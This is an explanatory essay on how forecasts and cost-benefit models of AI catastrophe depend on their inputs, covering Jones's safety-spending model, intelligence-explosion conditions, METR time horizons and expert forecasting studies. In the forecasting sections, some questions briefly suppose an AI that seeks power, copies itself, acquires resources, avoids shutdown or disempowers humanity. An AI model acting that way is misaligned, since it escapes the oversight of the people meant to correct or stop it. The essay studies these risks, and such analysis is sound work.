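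In the baseline case, safety spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that half, so the risk falls to 0.75%, as Jones notes in his slides of August 2025. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
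| Value of remaining life | $10 million (180 years of consumption) | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Every value within a range is equally likely. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations.

With every input at its baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. The simulation results depend a good deal on the upper limit for the initial risk. When Jones raises it from 2% to 10%, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending falls from 33.1% to 12.8%.

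### When the best budget is zero

Safety spending has diminishing returns in this model, so spending nothing is best only if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Calculating how much safety the first dollar buys takes three steps.

1. At x = 0, the probability of extinction falls at a rate of aφδ₀ as spending rises.
2. The value of a life at the moment of danger is lower than its value today. A 40-year-old with 40 years left has only 30 left after ten years, so Jones scales 180 years of consumption down to 135, and discounting brings it to about 120.
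3. Multiplying the two gives the value of the first dollar. If it is below 1, the best budget is zero.

Jones groups the terms differently. He calls φδ₀ × 120 the willingness to pay (WTP), since it is what people would give to be rid of all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. He also replaces a with ξT, which is close to it when ξ is small. The condition for spending nothing becomes

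ξT × WTP < 1

and at the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The first dollar is worth about three dollars.

Jones notes that the first dollar spent would be worth less than 1 dollar if φ or ξ fell fivefold, or if δ₀ fell tenfold. He doesn't give break-even values, but they follow from his approximation, which values that dollar at 3 dollars. Any input that simply multiplies the others can therefore fall to a third of its baseline before the decision changes. The last column repeats the calculation with the exact value of a, which raises the first dollar's value to 4.2 dollars.

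| Input | Spend nothing if it is below | Chance of that within its range | Same, without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable share, φ | 0.17 | 17% | 0.12 (12%) |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.17 | 17% | 0.15 (15%) |
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 0.33% | 17% | 0.24% (12%) |
| Value of remaining life | $3.3 million | 0 | $2.4 million (0) |
| Years until the danger, T | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 (0) |

Each row keeps the other inputs at their baselines. The value of life never changes the decision, because even the lowest figure Jones considers, $5 million, is well above break-even.

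Zero spending is best in 33.1% of the simulations, about twice the chance in any single row, because several inputs can be moderately low at once. If φ and ξ are both 0.25, each is above its break-even value, but the first dollar spent produces less than a dollar of benefit.

### What the inputs are worth knowing

The chance that learning a number would change a decision leaves out how much better the new decision would be, which the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) includes. Jones doesn't calculate EVPPIs, but his ranges are enough to calculate them for a choice between spending nothing and spending a sum so small that every dollar does as much good as the first.

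Averaged over all his ranges, $100 spent this way buys safety worth about $610. That is more than the $420 at the baseline, mainly because the benefit rises steeply as ξ approaches 0.99. Someone who can't learn more about the inputs should therefore spend the money. The table gives the value of learning an input before deciding.

| Input learned before deciding | Value per $100 of budget |
|---|---|
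| Both φ and ξ | $14 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | $7.50 |
| Removable share, φ | $4.10 |
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | $4.10 |
| Value of life, or years until the danger | $0 |

φ and δ₀ tie because only their product enters the model, and each varies between zero and twice its baseline. Since φ and ξ together describe what spending achieves, knowing the effectiveness of spending is worth more than three times as much as knowing the risk.

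These values are small next to an expected net gain of $510. Even learning every input would be worth at most $33, because spending is the wrong choice in only 33.1% of cases and never loses more than the $100. Jones's ranges therefore support spending a small budget, with little reason to delay it for more research.

But the argument depends heavily on the range for ξ. Suppose a sceptic accepts every other range but thinks a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 10% of the removable risk. On average, $100 then buys only about $33 worth of safety, so the sceptic should spend nothing. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the top of the range passes about 28%. Defending even a small budget against this sceptic requires a reason from outside the model to think that ξ could well be higher than that.

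### Whether to spend and how much

The ranking changes if the question is how large the budget should be. Jones varied one input at a time and recalculated the best budget, as a share of GDP.

| Input | Lower value | Higher value | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% | +14.9 |
| Removable share, φ | 0.2: 5.9% | 0.8: 20.8% | +14.9 |
| Value of life | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% | +11.9 |
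| Years until the danger, T | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% | −6.7 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.2: 7.2% | 0.8: 12.5% | +5.3 |

The value of life, which was irrelevant to the first question, now moves the budget by 12 points. This somewhat overstates its effect relative to φ and ξ, because its two test values span its whole range while theirs leave out the top and bottom fifths. Over the middle three-fifths of its range, the value of life would move the budget by about 7 points, which is still not negligible.

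Spending something on AI safety is worthwhile if the first dollar more than pays for itself. The budget should then grow until another dollar would only just pay for itself, and any change in the model's inputs shifts that point.

Effectiveness (ξ) drops from first place among the single inputs to last. When ξ is low, safety costs too much to be worth buying in quantity. When it is high, a modest budget removes most of the removable risk, so further spending achieves little. According to Jones's equation, the best budget peaks at 15.9%, when ξ is about 0.47, and is around 7% at both 0.2 and 0.99. A tornado chart would show only those two end points and miss the peak between them. Jones's baseline of 0.5 is close to the peak, so moderate errors in either direction hardly change the answer. The best budget stays between 15% and 16% for any ξ from 0.4 to 0.6.

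Somebody using the model should therefore first decide how large a budget they are considering. In his slides, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, and he told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he couldn't say exactly what it was. A government considering a first budget of $100 billion doesn't need to settle the value of a life, but one considering 10% of GDP does, and it also has to decide how much future people count. Including one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises Jones's baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

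### The evidence behind the inputs

There is a large literature on the value of life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies mostly infer it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of roughly $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other agencies had figures of about $12 million. Jones's range is similar.

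The most serious challenge to the value Jones puts on a life comes from *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on his paper. Chevalier points out that such values describe small risks to individuals, and asks what Americans have actually paid to avoid a risk to everybody. She uses asteroids as her example, putting US spending on planetary defence over a decade at a generous $3 billion and guessing that it halved the risk, which would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation. That is $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If her figure replaces his in Jones's condition for whether to spend on AI safety, the first dollar spent brings about 30 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero.

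A value of life outside Jones's range can therefore change the decision. Chevalier says that Jones's calculations may still be right about what a country ought to spend. Voters may misjudge small probabilities, and countries can leave the cost to others. Chevalier's figure also depends on an estimate that planetary defence removed half of the risk. If it had removed only a tenth, the same spending would imply a value of $3.7 million per life, and some spending would again be optimal in Jones's model.

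There are surveys on the risk itself, and new ones keep appearing, such as the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their estimates are opinions, but at least they come from many people outside Jones's project.

The ranges for φ and ξ have no comparable source. They cover almost every value from 0 to 1, which is an honest way to treat two unknown fractions, but no evidence has narrowed them. Jones comes close to acknowledging this in the slides, where the value-of-life argument is followed by the line "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" Jones then answers that question in the model with assumed values.

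In a discussion of the paper, Lashkari put two question marks over the quick calculation's value for effectiveness, an elasticity of 0.01. Multiplying it by the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death gives a budget of $1,000 per person. Lashkari's slide compares this with the full model's baseline of nearly $14,000 (16% of $86,000).

Most of the gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from the choice of how effective spending is assumed to be. In the full model's baseline the elasticity is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 used in the quick calculation. Some of that difference arises because the elasticity rises with spending, but even with a budget of 1.8% of GDP it would be about 0.06. Jones presents 0.01 as a lower bound, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they do show how widely the values he finds plausible range.

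Lashkari also doubts that anyone can say what the money would achieve. The downsides of Covid restrictions were fairly clear, but most published proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect AI development. If safety means slower progress, the benefits of AI arrive later, and a model with a separate safety budget leaves out that delay.

One commenter who hadn't read the paper noticed that Impatient_Longtermist's summary didn't cover how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and added that this "has to be modeled somehow, right".

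### Attempts to estimate what safety spending achieves

Shulman and Thornley make a case like Jones's for a wider set of dangers. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume this would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using deliberately cautious inputs, they value that reduction at $646 billion.

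The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk that they estimate for the decade. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, but write that a full defence would need "more detail than we can fit". Instead, they offer a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that match what we know of ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

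Cutting the risk by a thirtieth is a low bar, and for pandemics there is historical evidence to support that. Pandemics as bad as Covid have occurred about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%, and cutting it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States. There is no such record for AI. But the AI share of the package is small, at most $10 billion, so the package could pass the test even if that share achieved nothing.

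*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) explains that a safety programme's effect on the risk of catastrophe can't be measured directly, because a randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the programme and some without. Researchers could measure intermediate results, for example by comparing people who narrowly got into a fellowship with people who narrowly missed it. But a funder would still have to judge how much an extra paper or researcher lowers the risk.

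The essay's own estimate starts from the whole AI safety community and divides its cost by its effect.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years | 2.3 |
| Annual cost per person | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |

The estimated cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Most of that 700-fold range comes from the first row, a guess about effectiveness. NunoSempere also proposes that funders eagerly accept anything that costs less than about $5.4 million per 0.01 points, the price at which the available money could remove all the risk, and reject anything above about $3 billion. The whole estimate falls below the upper threshold but extends far to both sides of the lower one, so a funder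 can't use it to judge whether safety research is a bargain.

The same essay shows how easily a mistake can get into a number like this. It cites default settings from a model by Rethink Priorities in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in risk, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 points. But 0.6% is sixty times 0.01 points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million. The essay's figures put the project below its cost threshold for an eager yes, while the corrected figures are at least 24 times that threshold.

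Hazem (2026), a university student choosing between AI safety research and earning money to donate, built a smaller and more recent model. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem estimates that a new graduate who goes into safety research does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which funds cheap ways of saving lives in poor countries. The model assumes that each doubling of total research effort lowers the risk by 5% of its current value. Hazem took that figure from an internet forum comment and writes that "nobody has measured it empirically".

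About six weeks after publication, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out an error in a different input. Hazem had used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and credited it to the group, whose published estimate was 25%. Hazem couldn't say where 0.75% had come from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

The risk estimate was off by a factor of 33, but correcting it only strengthens the case for research. An error in the 5% could weaken that case. If the result is roughly proportional to the 5%, as the method suggests, someone able to donate $1 million a year should change careers once that figure falls to about 1%, or to about 0.03% with the corrected risk. The reader who checked the risk thought the other inputs looked about right, but this is a weak check on the 5% because there is nothing to compare it with.

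### The chance of doing harm

Two other commenters questioned whether safety research has a positive effect. MichaelDickens called the possibility of net harm the biggest omission from Hazem's model, and argued that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. EliezerYudkowsky wrote that the whole difficulty is getting the sign of the effect right.

Hazem suggested fixing this by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. On average, each doubling still lowers the risk by 8%. When harm and benefit are equally large, a modest chance of harm removes only a modest part of the value. In Jones's approximation, where the first dollar is worth three dollars, spending nothing becomes the better choice only if the chance of an equally large harm is more than one in three. That figure isn't absurd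 for someone who agrees with MichaelDickens about the past.

Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in November 2023 to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. In each simulation, a safety project may succeed, do nothing or backfire. Mo Putera lists the default settings for a small AI misalignment project in a comment under Hazem's post. The project has no effect in 96.4% of cases. When it has an effect, it does good 70% of the time and harm 30% of the time, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been.

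The average effect of such a project is positive, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61. It would be zero if the harm were about 2.3 times as large as the benefit, so the relative size of the harm needs as much checking as its probability. Both defaults are placeholders that users can change.

In this model, the value of averting extinction depends mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space, and little on the value of an individual life. This is because the space people occupy grows with the cube of speed × time if they settle outwards at a constant speed in every direction. If population grows in proportion to that space, the total number of years lived is proportional to speed³ × time⁴. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total by 8, and doubling the time multiplies it by 16.

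A few simulations with long, fast expansions can then outweigh all the others. At the settings Mo Putera lists, only about 5,400 of the standard 150,000 simulations have any effect, and in many of those there would have been no catastrophe to prevent. If one of the longest futures occurs in a simulation where the project backfired, the average for the whole run can be negative. Rethink Priorities found that when users allow a long future, the estimated value of a project switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it takes billions of simulations to get a stable estimate.

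More computing solves that problem, but the speed of expansion remains just as uncertain. How much this matters depends again on the decision. A donor choosing between extinction prevention and malaria nets has to estimate the size of the future. That estimate isn't needed to choose between two projects that both aim to prevent extinction, because it multiplies the value of both equally and cancels out. The chance of harm still matters to that choice because it can differ between the projects.

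The donor also has to consider the size of the future if it is correlated with the chance of harm. Rethink Priorities draws its inputs independently and warns that a correlation between these two could make the expected value of safety work "massively negative". Suppose humanity is equally likely to have a small future worth 1 and a large one worth 1,000, and that a project either adds that much value or removes the same amount. If the chance of harm is 35% in both cases, the project is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is 10% in the small future and 60% in the large one, the average is still 35%, but the expected value is about −100.

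## What forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on

Models of safety spending take the probability of catastrophe as an input. Forecasters usually build that probability from other inputs, such as the speed of AI progress and people's ability to stop a system that turns against them. Several researchers have tried to work out which of these matter most, and their rankings often don't match how much attention each input gets.

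### Whether AI research could speed itself up

AI companies already use AI in their research. Better AI speeds up the research, which leads to better AI. If this loop became strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power or staff, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. This matters to forecasts of catastrophe because people would have little time to notice and correct a dangerous system.

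In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out what an intelligence explosion would require. Easy discoveries run out, so each improvement takes more research than the last, and AI has to improve fast enough to make up for this. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

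If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but people still have to do the rest, and they become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of automated research labour doesn't grow. An explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

efficiency returns = gₑ / gᵣ > 1

capability returns = (k × s × gₕ) / ((1 − σ) × gᵣ) > 1

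The table describes the six inputs. Each g is a yearly logarithmic growth rate, so a quantity that grows 2.5-fold each year has a g of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The last column gives each input's Sobol index for whether an explosion occurs.

| Input | Central value | Range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, gₑ | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 times | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff, gᵣ | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 times | 0.11 |
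| How quickly long tasks become rare, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| How easily one research task substitutes for another, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to better software, s | 46% | 31% to 71% | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon, gₕ | doubles every 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 0.00 |

At the central values, the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Returns of 1.07 mean that every doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going.

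Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the distributions are meant to span the published evidence, which is too noisy to give a precise probability.

The ranking of the inputs is more informative. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24% of the variance. The other 76% is due to efficiency progress, including 31% from its interactions with those five inputs.

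The evidence on efficiency progress is poor. Tadepalli combines four estimates and gives half the weight to one of 1.17 a year in logarithms, based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Two others, which track the computing power needed to train language models and image classifiers, give 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth gives only 0.09 because it leaves out improvements that help only as models get bigger, which made up most of the gains between 2012 and 2023.

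With staff growing at the central rate, each of the three higher estimates gives efficiency returns between 1.07 and 1.36. The lowest gives about 0.1, which rules out an explosion. This split isn't visible in Tadepalli's distribution, which is centred on the average of the four estimates and has a width that reflects only each source's own reported error. Drawing from one source at a time would hardly change the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition, raising it from 56% to 57% by a rough calculation. But it would show that the most useful research is probably to settle whether gains that depend on scale should count when computing power is fixed, a question that making any one estimate more precise wouldn't answer.

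By contrast, task substitution is a low priority for review even though it has almost no evidence behind it. It measures how far extra work on one research task can make up for a shortage on another, and nobody has estimated it. Tadepalli borrows a value from models of economic growth and varies it across almost the whole range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. The Sobol index for task substitution is still only 0.02. This input affects only the capability condition, and if that condition were certain to hold, the share of draws with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%.

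These indices depend on what the model covers. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck, and AI with better judgement than the best humans about what to research, which could speed up progress. The staff growth data start in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so the ratio between them could easily be off by more than the 7% that separates the efficiency returns from the threshold.

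### METR's time horizon

The input at the bottom of Tadepalli's table is an AI's time horizon, one of the most closely watched numbers in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it as the length of task that the AI can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

METR pays people with relevant experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

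According to METR's January 2026 version, the horizon of the best systems doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on. If growth continued at a pace between those two, horizons would be three to five times as long by December 2026.

Longer horizons are harder to measure. The 2026 version has 228 tasks, but METR estimates that only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Nobody has recorded a successful human attempt at 26 of those, so their lengths are guesses. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and none scores above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale. An AI with a one-day horizon on these tasks can't necessarily do a day's work in an office.

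Tadepalli uses the horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. The estimate depends on k, the rate at which tasks become rarer as they get longer. At the central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. That value comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling then automates about 30% of the remaining work.

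The horizon's growth rate still has a Sobol index of about zero, partly because the capability condition has so much slack. With the other inputs at their central values, the condition would hold even if the horizon doubled only every 15 months. The index is also low because METR has already narrowed the doubling time to between 107 and 161 days. A low index can result from past scrutiny. If people knew only that the doubling time was between 100 days and three years, the growth rate would have a higher index in the same model.

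The same number is central to other forecasts. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person one working day, and a forecaster wants to know when it will manage tasks that take a month. That requires about 4.4 doublings, which take just over a year and a half at 131 days each but well over two years at 196. Such extrapolation was a main part of the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and outside critics focused on it. Tadepalli, by contrast, asks whether progress would eventually accelerate, and the answer doesn't depend on when any particular ability arrives.

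### A survey based on Carlsmith's six steps

Other forecasters ask people for the probabilities directly instead of modeling how AI will progress. In 2022 someone with a background in health economics entered the Future Fund's contest with a forecast based on Carlsmith's six steps. The forecast used a survey of 42 readers of three online forums where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and included a separate question about catastrophes that someone deliberately causes with an AI that is under control.

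Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. In each of 5,000 simulations, the author then multiplied a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. A single low answer makes the product small however high the other answers are, because even multiplying by 100% doesn't raise it.

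The summary figure for the simulations, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Very low probabilities pull it down a long way.

A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that a funder should use the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would cost 100 and its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Insurance against the full loss is then worth either 1 or 49, or 25 on average, so it is worth buying at 15. A buyer who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of only about 9%, would value the insurance at about 9 and turn it down.

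The author replied that both averages are poor substitutes for the full distribution, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. On this view, a funder should prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and pay for research to find out which world it is in. This is good advice about research, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the funder has to choose a budget before the research is done. If that choice is judged by expected value, the arithmetic mean is the right summary of the distribution.

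Another reader questioned mixing answers from different people. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average total is only 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one answer of 10%. Carlsmith had warned about this sort of correlation, and it appears in the survey data. The author recalculated the result, keeping each respondent's answers together.

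| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Missing answers may account for some of the difference. The author wasn't sure that their effect was small enough to ignore, but doubted that it was large enough to invalidate the method. Which figure is used matters a good deal for the contest. The Future Fund had put the risk at 15% and offered $1.5 million for an argument that would bring its estimate below 3%. A figure of 1.6% would qualify. An expected-value funder that trusts these respondents should use 17.3%, which is slightly above the fund's original estimate.

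The distribution is still useful for finding the inputs that separate low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Setting aside deliberate misuse, simulations with a risk below 3% differed most clearly from those with a risk above 35% in the answers about whether people would stop a misaligned AI before its power grew enough to permanently disempower humanity. If people have at least about a 60% chance of stopping it, the world is very likely to be a safe one. The self-described experts also disagreed with the others more about this step than about any other. They put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

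This ranking is less secure than Tadepalli's. The author compared graphs without calculating an index, and in the conclusion named the ease of alignment as the best early sign instead. The survey supports treating humanity's ability to stop a misaligned system as one of the most informative inputs, but not clearly as the most informative.

### Events that would change forecasters' minds

A simulation can rank only the inputs somebody has put into it, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts to supply their own. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Each named future events that would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. FRI turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for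 deciding the answers.

The researchers scored a question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would resolve on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, then

share resolved = 1 − [ P(c) × H(U if c) + P(not c) × H(U if not c) ] / H(U)

The measure works like a Sobol index but uses entropy instead of variance. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. They would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would then remove about 5% of their uncertainty on average.

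Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, taking about a minute on each, and FRI used these answers and some other rankings to choose a shorter list. The same superforecasters then gave full ratings to 13 of the 75. Between them, 11 experts also rated most of the 13, though each expert saw only a few. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives the average share of uncertainty resolved for some of the questions.

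| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030 AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050 developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
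| By 2030 experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070 AI investment is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians neglect it | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070 nobody has built an aligned AGI | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters would learn most from actual harm, and the experts from signs of whether alignment is working. But the samples are tiny, and none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' scores average about 0.5%, which is lower than the group's average for four other questions about 2030.

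The quick screening probably threw out good questions too. As a check, FRI had included two randomly chosen questions that had done badly in it. One of them, about companies letting AI buy goods and services by itself, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Anyone using this method should spend less effort writing questions and more rating them.

The comparison with popular forecasting questions is better supported. McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate some of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The outcome of a well-known bet on whether an AI will pass the Turing test by 2030 would resolve only 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A question's popularity is therefore a poor guide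 to how informative it is about catastrophe.

FRI also tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and making forecasts together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely converged. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited a development outside the debate, the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public.

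The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Sceptics would worry more after such a finding, since they trusted demonstrations more than theory, and the others would worry less without one. But the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress weren't strong cruxes, though people discuss them a great deal.

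Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. Sceptics gave a median of 90% for AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. The groups also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More evidence about whether powerful AI is coming would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

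All of these scores depend on people predicting how they would react to news, which is difficult. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the questions about 2030 had been settled by then. Events in those months may have changed their minds, or the exercise may have made them think harder. After three more years of rapid AI progress, anyone who uses the rankings should collect new forecasts.

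### Choosing what to measure next

A risk model can also guide the choice of which tests to run on AI systems. SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method for this, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain mainly with cyberattacks. Their models multiply four kinds of input:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

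One method splits the chance that a cyberattack succeeds into the steps of the attack, such as getting into a network and then stealing data. For each step, experts first estimate the chance of success without AI. They then answer a question such as "If this is the hardest test problem an AI can solve, how likely is a criminal group using it to succeed?" They repeat the question for about five problems of increasing difficulty to link test scores to the risk.

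One model can take a group of experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues need to decide which inputs to spend that time on. One rule is to skip estimating AI's effect on any step that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time. Even if AI made success at such a step certain, the total damage would rise by less than 18%, since 1 / 0.85 is about 1.18.

They give two ways to choose among the rest. The first is a sensitivity analysis that shows which input's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate. This suits a regulator with a risk limit better than a Sobol index does, because the regulator mainly wants to know whether the risk could exceed the limit, and a Sobol index is based on variance, which counts uncertainty in both directions. The second is to find the disagreement between experts that most affects the result.

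Suppose one expert thinks 10 groups would attempt an attack, with a 30% chance of success, and another thinks 1,000 would, with a 60% chance. Using the second expert's number of groups instead of the first's multiplies the estimated damage by 100, but using the second's chance of success only doubles it. Murray and colleagues expect quantities such as the number of attackers to matter most at first because, unlike probabilities, they aren't capped at 1.

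Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the experts share, so an input they agree on may still need checking. The sensitivity analysis also relies on experts knowing how uncertain they are. The models treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

The method improves on the survey of Carlsmith's steps in one respect. Each simulation takes all its inputs from a single expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, every input in the run is pessimistic.

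To save time, Murray and colleagues also use a language model in place of experts, giving it five invented professional profiles written to make its answers vary. That may be good enough for a rough estimate, but differences between the answers are weak evidence of where real specialists disagree, so they shouldn't be used to decide what to measure.

A small test of the human reviewers was more encouraging. The team altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning for them, and the expert objected to all three. A test with one expert and three altered numbers doesn't prove much, but anyone who relies on expert review could easily repeat it.

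### Importance to a forecast and importance to a decision

An input can matter a lot to a forecast without mattering to any decision. FRI's "value of information" score measures how much a person's beliefs would change. Unlike the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), it doesn't include what anyone would do differently.

How informative a question is and how useful it is to a funder can differ because of timing. The experts' most informative question was whether anyone will have built an aligned AGI by 2070. It won't be fully answered until 2070, which is too late for somebody deciding what to fund in the 2020s. The superforecasters' top question has a similar drawback, because it can be answered only after more than a million people have died. A less informative test that developers can run next year may be far more useful to a funder.

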